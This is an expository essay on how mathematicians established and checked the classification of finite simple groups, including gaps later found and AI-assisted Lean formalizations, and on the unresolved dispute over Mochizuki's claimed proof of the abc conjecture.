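Suppose the list is incomplete, and let G be a missing simple group with the fewest elements. Every simple group smaller than G is then on the list, so every proper subgroup of G breaks down into listed groups. Group theorists therefore know a lot about the internal structure of G before they know what G is. They sort the possibilities for G into types and show that G would have to be on the list in every case, which is a contradiction.

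The proof can use the classification without being circular because it applies the theorem only to groups smaller than G. G was chosen as a smallest simple group missing from the list, so every smaller simple group is on it.

In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed showing that the centralizer of an involution leaves only a few possibilities for the whole simple group. An involution is an element that has some effect but is undone by repeating it, such as a swap of two cards. Its centralizer is the subgroup of all elements that commute with it, meaning that doing the two in either order gives the same result. In a simple group whose elements don't all commute, this centralizer is always smaller than the group.

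The method needs an involution, which a group has only if it has an even number of elements. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 that every finite simple group other than the clock groups has an even number of elements. Their proof filled 255 pages. According to Solomon, understanding it became almost essential for anyone who wanted to keep working on the classification.

Matrices give an idea of how the rest of the argument divides into cases. A matrix with −1 in the first m places of its diagonal, 1 in the other r places, and 0 everywhere else is an involution, because its square is the identity matrix. The invertible matrices that commute with it are those made up of an m × m block and an r × r block on the diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. These matrices form its centralizer, which therefore contains two smaller groups of the same kind, and the simple groups inside those are already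 on the list.

The example fails in a number system where 1 + 1 = 0. There −1 equals 1, so the matrix is the identity. The involutions in such a system look different, and their centralizers contain a large normal subgroup whose size is a power of 2 instead of the useful blocks. The proof needs other methods for these groups.

| What G looks like | How group theorists deal with it |
|---|---|
| It has an odd number of elements | Feit and Thompson's theorem |
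| It has few independent involutions that commute with each other | Separate theorems identify all such groups |
| Some involution's centralizer contains a suitable block | They take each possible block in turn and find every group it could come from |
| It lacks such blocks but is large enough to study through an odd prime | They use elements of odd prime order instead of involutions |
| It lacks such blocks and is too small for that method | The quasithin theorem |

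The table leaves out many subcases, but it shows why so many people could work at once, each taking the theorems from other rows as given. This also meant that an error in one row could affect the others. If a quasithin group were missing from the list, the mathematicians working on the third row would not have tried it as a block and might have missed larger groups built around it.

### How long is the proof?

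Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* put the proof's length at 15,000 pages in 1985, and many later accounts repeat that figure. In 2015 Scientific American added that some people put it closer to 10,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Axiom gives roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The historian Alma Steingart's *A group theory of group theory* (2012) gives 5,000 to 10,000 journal pages in 300 to 500 articles.

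The estimates depend on what one counts. The original papers overlap, identify some families of groups several times, and rely on textbooks and older theorems. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a formalization project that lists 715 papers and books. None of these figures comes from an official table of contents, because the authors never agreed on one. This mattered when people needed to know whether every part was finished.

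### The quasithin case

The "small" groups in the last row of the table are called quasithin. Let H be a subgroup of G whose number of elements is a power of 2 greater than 1. The elements g of G that satisfy gHg⁻¹ = H, the condition used to define "normal", form a 2-local subgroup. G is quasithin if no 2-local subgroup contains three independent commuting elements of the same odd prime order. The method for larger groups needs at least three such elements.

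Daniel Gorenstein, who did most to organize the classification, presented a 16-step plan for it in 1972. Solomon recalls that no other leading group theorist then expected to see it completed that century. By a 1976 conference in Duluth, individuals or pairs had claimed all the major remaining pieces, including the quasithin groups, which Geoff Mason claimed.

Until about 1975, some people and seminars had always made a serious effort to read most of the new papers, which often ran to 200 pages. Between 1976 and 1980, at least 3,000 pages of dense preprints arrived and, by Solomon's account, overwhelmed the community. Mason's typescript on quasithin groups was part of this backlog. He announced his result in about 1980 and slowly circulated some 800 pages, section by section, to a few people.

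Mason never published it. David Goldschmidt had meanwhile suggested a different approach, the amalgam method, and several others were writing good papers with it. According to Solomon, Mason abandoned his almost finished paper because he thought this method was better than his own and expected it to produce a new proof of the quasithin theorem soon.

In 1983 Gorenstein announced that the classification was complete, though some accounts date the announcement to 1980 or 1981. He was wrong about the state of the proof for quasithin groups. Other mathematicians went on to use the classification in their own work.

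According to Solomon, no one noticed until 1989 that Mason's typescript left certain small subcases untreated. Michael Aschbacher wrote a supplement that began where the typescript ended and distributed it in 1992. But the supplement assumed the results Mason said he had proved. Aschbacher had read the typescript only superficially, and some lemmas seemed to be missing even from the part it covered.

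In February 1995, Solomon wrote in the *Notices* of the American Mathematical Society that Aschbacher had filled the gap, though the combined manuscript still needed editing. In January 1996, Aschbacher and Stephen Smith started over. Their progress report, *Quasithin Groups* (1998), describes a new and more general classification of these groups. They published the full proof in 2004 in two volumes totaling 1,221 pages, and it added no new group to the list.

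The page count overstates how much was missing in 1983, since Aschbacher and Smith replaced Mason's work rather than completing it. Even so, the original proof lacked a complete argument for one of its main cases for more than two decades. This was mainly a failure to keep track of what had been proved. No proof of the quasithin case had been published, so nobody had accepted a false step in one. People believed the case was done because a capable mathematician had announced it and a long typescript existed.

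Extra referees for the published papers would probably not have helped, since each paper could be sound while a required proof was still missing. Somebody needed to go through the list of required theorems and ask where the finished proof of each one was and who had read it.

### A missing cover

Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon closed a smaller gap in 2008, concerning the Mathieu group M₂₂, a sporadic group with 443,520 elements. A centralizer may contain a cover of a simple group rather than the simple group itself. A cover is a larger group that becomes the simple one if you ignore certain elements that commute with everything. Group theorists therefore need to know all the covers to go through all the possible blocks.

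Calculations published in the 1960s gave the size of the largest cover of M₂₂ as 3 times that of M₂₂ and then, in a correction, as 6 times. Pierre Mazet showed in 1979 that it is 12 times. Because of the earlier mistake, the classification had left out some covers. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormaTheoria*, describe this as an omitted case that Harada and Solomon repaired.

Unlike the quasithin gap, this one started with a wrong calculation. But anyone who checked only the cases the papers treated could have found every argument correct. To notice the omission, a referee would have had to recalculate the covers or know about Mazet's result.

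### Reasons for trust and doubt

Aschbacher has never claimed that the proof is free of errors. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article, quotes his remark that nobody can write out a very long and complicated argument without making a mistake. He argues that the theorem can still be trusted because any single error can very probably be repaired. Group theorists know many ways to reach most of the intermediate results, so if one argument fails they can usually find another.

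The strength of this argument depends on how unlikely an irreparable error is. Suppose the proof contains 500 errors, each with an independent one in 100,000 chance of being irreparable. The chance that at least one is irreparable is then about 0.5%. If each error's chance is instead one in 1,000, the overall chance rises to 39%. Nobody had measured how often errors are irreparable, so Aschbacher's confidence rested on his experience of repairing such proofs.

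Another reason for trust is that mathematicians often use the theorem to prove statements about finite groups, by checking each family and each sporadic group. If the list were missing a group, somebody might have run into a contradiction by now. Nobody has found another sporadic group since the 1970s, after a decade of rapid discoveries. But this evidence is limited, because somebody who assumes that the list is complete isn't testing whether it is, and a missing group would lead to a contradiction only if other work happened to reach it.

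Jean-Pierre Serre objected to calling the classification a theorem before the quasithin case was finished. In an interview after he received the Abel Prize in 2003, he said he had argued about it with group theorists for years. They told him that there was no gap, only something that had not been written up, and mentioned an incomplete 800-page manuscript, but Serre considered that a gap. He welcomed the new proof by Aschbacher and Smith, but wanted other experts to check it before he celebrated.

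Serre was right to call this a gap, even if experts expected to fill it later. The group theorists correctly predicted that the theorem would survive, but nobody had yet finished the work needed to confirm it.

In *The Status of the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2004), Aschbacher wrote that, to his knowledge, the quasithin volumes closed the last gap in the original proof, so for the moment people could regard the classification as a theorem. He also urged his colleagues to write a more reliable proof, to make further gaps less likely. Harada and Solomon's paper appeared four years later.

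Brian Davies raised a broader worry in *Whither Mathematics?* (2005). He cited the classification as a proof too complex for any individual to be sure of all of it, and he thought mathematics would have to live with more such proofs. Harada and Solomon's repair shows that specialists can find and fix omissions, but it does not settle that worry, because they found this one decades after the announcement.

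### Can a group of people know what no member has checked?

If no individual has checked the whole proof, it isn't obvious who knows that the theorem is true. One answer is that each mathematician knows it through testimony. A group theorist who checked one case can take a colleague's word for the others, as people in every science do, provided that somebody has checked each of them. When Gorenstein and others relied on the quasithin theorem in 1983, they were relying on Mason, who had not finished the proof.

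Steingart argues that the community's knowledge was never wholly in print. Group theorists passed on techniques in conversation and through teaching, and the published papers were shorthand for arguments specialists had already settled among themselves. Schievelbusch's *Report on a Talk on the Classification of Finite Simple Groups* gives some historical support for this. It describes reconstructing the contacts between twenty core members of the project from letters and interviews as well as joint publications. Remmert and Waldecker (2026), in *Big mathematics*, treat the classification as possibly the first case of mathematics on this scale, and they are studying the role of trust and consensus in it.

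Steingart argues that this knowledge could also be lost, a danger she calls "uninvention". The papers would still be in libraries, but once the specialists had gone, nobody would know which papers were needed or how to put them together.

Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell build on her history in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2023). They argue that any good account of what mathematicians know about the classification must be thoroughly social, and that this knowledge can't be reduced to what individuals know. In support of this view, the reasons for believing the theorem are spread over many people, none of whom can give them all. The same is true of Flyspeck's contributors, but they had a kernel that checked how the pieces fitted together.

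A sceptic can reply that talk of group knowledge adds little. If each part has a reader who checked it, and somebody has confirmed that the parts cover every case, then individuals can learn both facts from each other in the ordinary way. If either condition fails, the proof still has a gap, even if we say that the group knows the theorem. Before 2004 the community had a justified and true belief in the classification and acted as though it knew the theorem, but it had no complete proof because the quasithin case was unfinished. So even if a group can know something that none of its members has checked as a whole, some member must have checked each part, and the group needs a reliable way to find out when nobody has.

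### The second-generation proof

Gorenstein saw that the scattered original proof was not a satisfactory end to the project. In 1982, a year before the announcement, he started a revision with Richard Lyons and Solomon. They aimed to write a complete, coherent proof in one series of books. In 1995, Solomon expected the series to take about twelve volumes. The proof would still assume some outside results, mainly the odd order theorem and the basic properties of the sporadic groups.

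The revisers had the advantage of knowing the final list, whereas mathematicians in the 1960s and 1970s were still discovering sporadic groups while trying to prove that there were no more. The revisers could also sort the cases more efficiently, so they didn't identify the same family several times.

But this efficiency makes the parts less independent. The first-generation proof included many stand-alone theorems about special cases, which a reader could check separately. The revised proof puts off many of these cases until stronger assumptions are available. As a result, some of the old theorems no longer have fairly short proofs of their own and follow only from the whole classification, so a reader who wants to check just one of them has more to read.

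Gorenstein died in 1992, and the first volume came out in 1994. Five more followed by 2005, but the seventh didn't appear until 2018. Ten volumes had appeared by 2023, and Inna Capdeboscq co-wrote the most recent two. Aschbacher and Smith wrote their quasithin volumes so that the new proof could use them too. The new proof was supposed to take about 5,000 pages. The books have already passed that, and several more volumes were in preparation as of 2023. Lyons and Solomon have since published a paper on groups just beyond the quasithin range.

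The people who understand the proof best are getting old. Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon, who wrote a 350-page overview of the classification, are now emeritus professors. A 2015 Scientific American article presented the revision as a race to save the theorem before its proof was lost. Younger mathematicians are working on alternatives. *Finite Groups, Fusion Systems and Applications* (Capdeboscq, Henke and Liebeck, 2025) reports on a workshop about fusion systems, a newer theory that could lead to a different proof of part of the classification.

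### Formal proofs of the odd order theorem and the classification

Georges Gonthier and his collaborators finished a formal proof of the odd order theorem in 2012, after six years of work, using the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. According to Nie and colleagues, the theorem itself took about 40,000 lines and the whole project about 150,000, including libraries of basic algebra that others could reuse. The team worked mainly from two books that had reorganized Feit and Thompson's 1963 proof and made it clearer.

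The original paper is 255 pages long, less than 2% of the 15,000-page proof of the classification. At the same rate per page, the Coq team would have needed around 350 years to formalize the full classification. This comparison is rough, since the team would not have had to build the libraries again, but it shows why a formal proof of the classification seemed a long way off.

Even stating the classification formally takes work. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) stated it in Lean without attempting a proof. He had to define the infinite families and the sporadic groups precisely enough for Lean to accept them. To skip the proofs he needed along the way, he added an axiom that any proposition is true. The axiom was a legitimate placeholder in a project about statements, but it would make a formal proof worthless.

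Several projects using Lean made progress in 2026. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) constructs groups on the list but leaves out the proof that the list is complete. Nie and colleagues used AI agents to reconstruct a large part of that proof from the literature. In about seven months they produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean, including the odd order theorem and the Bender–Suzuki theorem, one of the results that the later cases depend on. Like the Flyspeck team, they found that different sources may use the same word for different things, which makes faithful translations of those sources incompatible.

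On 26 October 2026 Axiom, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, announced a formal proof of the whole classification. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The formalization follows the first-generation proof. Axiom says that most of the problems it found in the literature were minor, such as typographical errors and missing conditions, but that 34 were noteworthy.

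The most serious of these concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which group theorists use to control the centralizers of involutions. For any group H, let O(H) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines a group G as unbalanced if it has an involution with centralizer C such that O(C) is not contained in O(G).

The even shuffles of seven cards form an unbalanced group. Let t be the shuffle that swaps cards 1 and 2 and also swaps cards 3 and 4. Rotating cards 5, 6 and 7 commutes with t, and the two rotations together with "do nothing" form the largest normal subgroup of odd order in the centralizer of t. The whole group is simple and has an even number of elements, so its own largest normal subgroup of odd order contains only "do nothing". The group is unbalanced because this subgroup does not contain the rotations. The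 theorem lists the unbalanced groups so that the classification can deal with them separately.

The formalization started from a proof that John Walter published in 1986. Huxiu reports that the proof assumed a certain family of groups was closed under an operation, meaning that applying the operation within the family always gives another member of the family. The even numbers, for example, are closed under addition, but the odd numbers aren't. However, applying the operation to a group called PSL₂(49) gives a group that the family's definition excludes. The assumption was therefore false, and the faulty step had stood for forty years.

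The theorem was still true. Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, who, according to Huxiu, helped find another route based on a theory Solomon had put forward in 1976. The AI system then proved a new result that completed the repair. Huxiu says that Axiom could have borrowed a proof from the second generation but would have had to formalize much more material.

If the formalization is correct, Aschbacher was right that the errors in the classification could be repaired. A correct formalization would also rule out an omission like the quasithin one, because the kernel rejects a theorem if any case lacks a proof, unless someone has added an axiom that covers that case. People still have to check that there is no such axiom and that the formal list of groups is the intended one. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (12 November 2026) warns that AI-generated code has to pass some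 tests before such a claim can be relied on.

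## The disputed proof of the abc conjecture

The gaps in the classification lasted for decades because few people were looking for them. With the disputed proof of the abc conjecture, specialists have known since 2018 which passage to look at, but they still disagree about whether anything is missing from it. Shinichi Mochizuki, of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) at Kyoto University, announced the proof in August 2012. A journal published it in 2021, but according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most of the field still regards the conjecture as open.

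### The conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c and no common prime factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide any of the three numbers. Normally d is larger than c. For example, 3 + 4 = 7 gives d = 42. The triple 3 + 125 = 128 is an exception. Since 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and d is 30.

Mathematicians measure how unusual a triple is by its quality, which is log c divided by log d. The quality of 3 + 125 = 128 is log 128 / log 30, or about 1.43, so 128 is about 30 to the power 1.43. The quality of 3 + 4 = 7 is only about 0.52.

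*The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012) states the conjecture as the claim that, for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples satisfy c > d^(1+ε), that is, have a quality above 1 + ε. The triple 3 + 125 = 128 is one of these exceptions when ε is 0.4, since 30^1.4 is about 117, but not when ε is 0.5, since 30^1.5 is about 164.

The conjecture would be false without the ε, because infinitely many triples have a quality above 1. One family of them is 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ. The middle number is always divisible by 8, but 2 is counted only once in d, so the different primes in 9ⁿ − 1 multiply to at most (9ⁿ − 1)/4. The only other prime in d is 3, so d is at most three quarters of 9ⁿ − 1, which is less than c.

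Many other statements about whole numbers would follow from the conjecture. Suppose, for example, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for some n of at least 4, with no common factor. These powers have the same prime factors as a, b and c, so d, the product of the distinct primes, is less than c³. Then d^(4/3) is less than c⁴, which is at most cⁿ, so the triple is an exception for ε = 1/3. If the abc conjecture is true, there are only finitely many such exceptions, and so at most finitely many counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem with exponents from 4 up.

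### What the theory tries to do

In logarithmic form, the conjecture is that log c is at most (1 + ε) log d plus a constant, which depends on ε and allows for the finitely many exceptions. Proving this requires an upper bound on a size. Mochizuki tries to obtain one with his inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), by showing that a certain size hardly changes when it is multiplied by a large number N.

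If the size h satisfies N × h ≤ h + E, where E is a margin of error, then h is at most E/(N − 1). For example, if N is 10 and E is 18, h is at most 2. In IUT, h is the height of an elliptic curve, which roughly measures the size of the numbers in the curve's equation. A triple a + b = c leads to the elliptic curve y² = x(x − a)(x + b), so a good enough bound on the heights of such curves gives a bound on c.

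*On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) explains the idea with powers. Take two copies of the whole numbers, A and B, and match each number x in B with xᴺ in A. If N is 3, then 2 in B matches 8 in A, and 3 matches 27. The two copies share multiplication under this matching. For example, 2 × 3 is 6 in B, and 6 matches 216, which is 8 × 27 in A. They do not share addition, because 2 + 3 is 5 in B, and 5 matches 125, whereas 8 + 27 is 35 in A. Size, measured by logarithm, grows by a factor of N from B to A, so log 8 is 3 × log 2.

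Mochizuki then looks for a procedure that starts from what the copies share and reconstructs part of the addition in both at once, up to a small margin of error. Such a procedure would give a common setting for comparing a size with N times that size, and the bound would follow. He writes that this seems hopeless at first glance for the ordinary whole numbers. It works in one simple case, when N is a prime and only remainders after division by N matter. For any prime p, (x + y)ᵖ and xᵖ + yᵖ leave the same remainder when divided by p. For example, (2 + 3)³ = 125 and 2³ + 3³ = 35 both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

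Mochizuki handles the case he needs with anabelian geometry, the study of how to recover number systems and geometric objects from their groups of symmetries. The two copies share those groups, just as they share multiplication. His theory takes up four long papers, which build on a series of earlier ones.

The dispute concerns the third paper. Theorem 3.11 describes what Mochizuki calls a common container, which holds parts of both copies' number systems up to certain ambiguities. Corollary 3.12 compares the sizes of two reference objects, the q-pilot and the Θ-pilot. In the example with powers, the q-pilot corresponds to x, the Θ-pilot to xᴺ, and the Θ-link to the matching between the copies. The corollary's inequality bounds the height, and the fourth paper works out the numerical consequences, including the abc conjecture.

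### The Scholze–Stix objection

Kiran Kedlaya of the University of California, San Diego, recalls in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that many number theorists new to the subject made a concerted effort to read the papers at a workshop in Oxford in 2015. They also read and presented Mochizuki's earlier papers. He found the effort enlightening, but it led to no breakthrough.

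In March 2018 Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki. Afterwards they wrote a manuscript arguing that the proof fails at Corollary 3.12. The copies A and B illustrate their objection, though the real theory is far more complicated.

Each copy has its own number line for measuring sizes. The copies have the same structure, so Scholze and Stix identify them in the obvious way. The number 2 in B becomes the number 2 in A, and a size of 5 on one line becomes a size of 5 on the other.

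But the link between the copies matches x with xᴺ, so it takes a size h on B's line to N × h on A's. If we carry h across by the link and bring it back by the obvious identification, we get N × h on B's line instead of h. A diagram of maps commutes when every route between two points gives the same result, so this diagram doesn't commute.

To make the diagram commute, we have to build a factor of N into one of the maps, and then the inequality no longer bounds h. The bound came from N × h ≤ h + E. Once both sides use the same scale, the h on the right also becomes N × h, which gives N × h ≤ N × h + E. This is true, but it implies only that E isn't negative.

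For a chosen prime ℓ, IUT uses several powers at once: the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on, up to ((ℓ − 1)/2)². If ℓ is 11, the powers are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, which average 11. The average for any ℓ is ℓ(ℓ + 1)/12, so the correcting factor grows in proportion to ℓ², and mathematicians write it as O(ℓ²).

There is little disagreement about this calculation. Project LANA, a team trying to formalize the theory in the proof assistant Lean, examined the calculation in an interim report of July 2026. Wolfgang Keller quoted the relevant passages in a comment under Woit's blog post *Various and Sundry* (2026). The team agrees that the diagram doesn't commute, and that a correcting factor of O(ℓ²) would make the inequality too weak to prove the abc conjecture. The question is whether Mochizuki's proof ever goes round the loop.

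### Keeping the copies apart

Mochizuki replies that Scholze and Stix treated as the same things that his theory keeps distinct. Matching 2 with 8 is harmless while the 2 belongs to B and the 8 to A. If you drop the labels and treat A and B as one copy, you get the contradiction 2 = 8. According to the LANA report, he wrote in his response that the problem "occurs whenever one works within a single holomorphic structure/ring theory". So he accepts that their version of the argument fails, but says that it isn't the argument he made.

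Mochizuki's second complaint is that Scholze and Stix simplified the theory to its basic setup and left out the reconstruction algorithms, which are supposed to make the two copies comparable. James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length and wrote a report on the theory, describes this complaint in the comments on Woit's post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*.

Other mathematicians find the labels unconvincing. David Roberts, commenting on the same post, compares them to two people writing their names on their own copies of the complex numbers in case something goes wrong. Mathematicians routinely treat copies with the same structure as the same object, and doing so does not normally invalidate a sound argument.

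Boyd came to sympathize with Scholze and Stix. As he understands the theory, it treats a certain collection of primes as if it were equivalent to all the primes, and the labels hide the resulting contradiction. He compares this to entering the two sides of a faulty equation on separate computers so that neither reports an error. In this analogy, Scholze and Stix entered both sides on the same computer. Mochizuki has denounced Boyd's report.

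The computer analogy assumes that there is an error to hide. Matching x in one copy with x³ in another is legitimate, and someone who then identifies the two copies has changed the construction. But Mochizuki has to compare sizes across the copies to get an inequality. If he doesn't use the obvious identification, he has to say what he uses instead and prove that it works. Kedlaya kept in touch with some of the experts and concluded that the apparent inconsistency came from a miscommunication. This persuaded him that the proof's status was unresolved, not that the proof was correct.

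Scholze put his own view more strongly in a 2020 comment, quoted by a reader of Woit's blog: "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work". The 2018 manuscript reported that Mochizuki could give no convincing argument for the step and explained why the argument he seemed to have in mind would fail. Woit says it did not claim to prove that the gap was unfixable.

### Publication, and an attempt at repair

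The four papers appeared in 2021 in *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, the journal of Mochizuki's institute. He was its editor-in-chief, but the journal said he took no part in handling them. Publication did not persuade the critics. The journal has never released its referees' reports, so nobody outside the journal can tell how the referees satisfied themselves about Corollary 3.12.

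By then fewer people were trying to understand IUT. Kedlaya says these efforts stalled because progress was slow and many mathematicians believed that Scholze and Stix had found a fundamental inconsistency. Three months after the announcement, O'Neil had argued that people who claim a proof are responsible for convincing others, and that nobody else is obliged to work it out for them.

Mochizuki describes the impasse as two vicious circles. In the first, he tells people that the logic of the disputed part is simple, and they take this as an insult or refuse to believe that anything so simple could yield the abc inequality. In the second, he tells them that they must study the papers in detail to understand that logic rigorously, but they won't put in years of work without some confidence that the theory is correct.

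Kirti Joshi has tried to rescue the proof with his own theory. In *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller spaces II* (2023), he claims to prove a local version of Corollary 3.12, meaning one that concerns number systems built around a single prime p. In these systems, two numbers are close together if a high power of p divides their difference. The abc conjecture involves all the primes at once, so a local version is only part of what the proof needs.

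By 2025 Joshi was claiming the whole result. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) calls Mochizuki's proof incomplete and says that his own papers supply a robust version of the theory. In his view, Mochizuki never adequately defined the structures that are supposed to differ between the copies, and so could not show that two different ones exist. He says Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that there can't be more than one such structure.

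Woit reports that Mochizuki and Scholze both strongly disagree with Joshi, and that every expert he has asked is pessimistic about Joshi's proof. Woit hopes a journal will find a willing referee for it, but sees little point in discussing the proof until some expert other than Joshi is convinced and can explain it. These reactions don't show that Joshi is wrong, especially since he says both sides made mistakes. But his papers add another long argument that few people are willing to check.

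### Mochizuki's Lean code

In April 2026 Mochizuki published a progress report on formalizing IUT, joint work with Yuichiro Hoshi, Go Yamashita and others. He already considers the logic simple and correct, so he wants to formalize it in Lean less to verify it than to communicate it in a form readers can't misinterpret.

His plan has five stages. The first is the derivation of Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11. The second is Theorem 3.11 itself, taking the first two papers as given, and the third is those two papers. The fourth covers the earlier work those papers rely on, and the fifth covers the numerical estimates in the fourth paper. In April his group was early in the first stage. He expects the group will have to write the code for the first two stages itself. He says many more mathematicians understand the other stages, so other groups could formalize those, perhaps with AI systems.

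He divided the disputed passage in two to formalize it. He moved one operation from the corollary to an earlier point in the argument, which produced an intermediate statement he calls "3.11.5". The published papers do not use that name. The existing code covers the passage from "3.11.5" to the corollary. Mochizuki says the crucial comparison of the two pilots takes place in this passage. His group was still writing code for the passage from Theorem 3.11 to "3.11.5".

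He says that this code recorded the logic of the final portion of IUT "in a nonnegatable fashion", and that it got him out of the vicious circles with mathematicians who knew Lean well but IUT only superficially. He also calls the code skeletal and not yet suitable for release, and adds that how well it communicates depends on how well the reader already understands the setup. The progress report describes the code with diagrams but doesn't print it.

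Without the code, it is hard to judge how much this settles. Lean will accept a proof that one statement implies another even if nobody has proved the first. For a time, Flyspeck's main text was a theorem of this kind, which assumed the nonlinear inequalities. If "3.11.5" already contains the claim that critics want Mochizuki to prove, the code could be entirely correct and the disputed step would have moved to the passage before it.

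### Project LANA

ZEN Mathematics Center (2026), a research institute of the online ZEN University in Japan, announced Project LANA ("Lean for Anabelian Geometry") on 31 March 2026. Work had begun in autumn 2023 and in earnest in September 2024, but the members had kept the project's existence secret. They want to build a Lean library for anabelian geometry and to use Lean to verify IUT, without taking sides in the dispute.

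Fumiharu Kato of ZEN University leads the team. The other core members are Kedlaya, Hoshi, Johan Commelin of Utrecht University and Adam Topaz of the University of Alberta. Commelin and Topaz had led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized a theorem of Scholze's. About seven younger researchers also take part. Commelin had said he would consider using Lean on IUT only if experts in the theory were involved. Hoshi is such an expert, and he works at RIMS and on Mochizuki's own formalization.

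The team met for intensive sessions in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. Hoshi's task was to explain the theory to the others as fully as he could, especially the logic leading from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. In March he wrote that many members still felt there was "some insurmountable wall there", and he partly blamed his own explanations. Topaz said that the team had repeatedly run into the same point from different directions. They could now describe it precisely enough to state it in Lean, but they had not got past it.

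This is a much better test of the step than the 2018 visit to Kyoto, because the readers had well over a year to study it, and a colleague who accepts the theory was willing to answer their questions. They had little reason to want it to fail. Kedlaya said he was prepared to spend social capital on bringing the project to mainstream researchers if it reached a positive conclusion.

The team presented its interim report on 17 July 2026. The center's summary, *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (ZEN Mathematics Center, 2026), says that many members still find two points in the derivation of Corollary 3.12 unclear. First, the derivation calculates the size of the q-pilot, the object that plays the part of x, in two ways, and the original papers don't clearly explain why the two calculations are "tautologically equivalent", or equal because of what they mean. Second,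 the reconstruction algorithm has several possible outputs, and the papers don't clearly explain how to identify one of them with the data that the input determines.

A small example shows why the second point matters. Suppose a calculation produces a list of numbers, none of them above 5. A reader who has checked every entry can conclude from the list that a number x is at most 5 only if they also know that x is on it.

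The interim report also explains where the team disagrees with Scholze and Stix. In their manuscript, the sizes of the two pilots belong to different sides of the link, so comparing them requires going round the loop, which introduces the extra factor. On LANA's reading of Corollary 3.12, the proof makes the comparison within one copy, on one side of the link, and so never needs the loop. The diagram's failure to commute would then not by itself show a defect in Mochizuki's strategy.

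The team finds the difficulty elsewhere, in a compatibility that the report labels (9-1). On its analysis, the final inequality depends on (9-1), which the members call "not manifestly false" but have no proof of. The center's summary doesn't mention the label, but its two unclear points probably amount to (9-1), since both concern why two things that the theory obtains in different ways should agree. If (9-1) is false or nobody can prove it, this route to the inequality fails even if Scholze and Stix were wrong about the loop.

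LANA suspends judgement on whether IUT proves the abc conjecture. It doesn't rule out a mathematical gap, but says the difficulty might instead be that its members don't understand the theory deeply enough. This caution is easier to understand given that Hoshi, who knows the theory far better than his colleagues, writes about what they find hard rather than any doubts of his own.

### Did the refereeing fail?

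Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University who has followed the dispute on his blog for years, draws a firmer conclusion from the same report. He says LANA has found a precise gap at the point where Scholze and Stix said in 2018 that there was a problem. Mochizuki says that two different things are the same, but LANA can see no argument for this and nobody has supplied one. In Woit's view, the journal published a proof with a gap, so its refereeing failed.

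Keller objected that LANA explicitly disagrees with Scholze and Stix about where the problem lies. Woit answered that Scholze and Stix had pointed to the right step and had correctly reported that Mochizuki could not justify it. He described their account of why the argument would fail as only their best attempt to understand what Mochizuki meant. Keller and Woit are partly talking about different things, since LANA's report supports Scholze and Stix about where the problem lies, in the passage from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, but not about its cause.

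Woit calls his view a non-expert opinion. He used to check such views with experts but has stopped, largely because they told him long ago that it was a waste of time.

His case is strong as far as the printed papers go. Kedlaya, Topaz and Commelin are the kind of readers authors in this field write for, and with Hoshi's help they could not find the reason for the step in the papers or work it out themselves. The referees may have understood something these readers missed, but if so, they should have asked Mochizuki to write it down, because journals use referees so that other specialists can rely on a result without repeating the whole check.

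It is harder to say whether anyone can fill the gap. One team's work can't show that a step has no proof. The group theorists who told Serre that the proof of the quasithin case just hadn't been written up turned out to be right about the theorem. But other specialists agreed on what such a proof had to establish, and eventually wrote one. Fourteen years after Mochizuki's announcement, nobody has written a version of this step that convinces people outside his circle.

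Mochizuki, Scholze and Stix do not appear to have answered the interim report in public, though Mochizuki often posts his responses only on his own website. Spektrum reports that Mochizuki and Stix refuse to speak to journalists and that hardly any other expert now wants to comment. Some mathematicians are trying to work around the dispute. Benjamin Collas, also at Kyoto University, is organizing an international research year for 2027 and 2028. He hopes colleagues will use it to collaborate on related geometry away from the contested parts of IUT. Boyd says that Mochizuki has said on record that he isn't particularly interested in abc.

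### Why one step held up the whole proof

The disputed proof of the abc conjecture depends on Corollary 3.12, so readers can't make up for doubts about this step by checking the others more carefully. Most long proofs have steps like this, and a doubtful one doesn't usually cause years of deadlock. When Nick Katz questioned a step in Wiles's proof, they agreed about what was missing, and Wiles started to repair it.

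That seems to be the usual pattern. A mathematician who comments on Woit's blog as DL has pointed out perhaps eight to ten errors in other people's claimed proofs over ten years. Typically the authors think for a few days that DL has misunderstood, then agree there is a gap and spend a couple of months trying to fix it before withdrawing the claim.

Mochizuki and his critics, Scholze and Stix, never agreed on what the step means. Scholze and Stix tried to make it easier to check by removing everything they thought was inessential. If Mochizuki had accepted their version as a fair summary, their calculation would have refuted his argument. He replied that they had removed the distinctions that make it work, and so had refuted a different theory. Scholze and Stix regard those distinctions as labels that make no difference to the proof.

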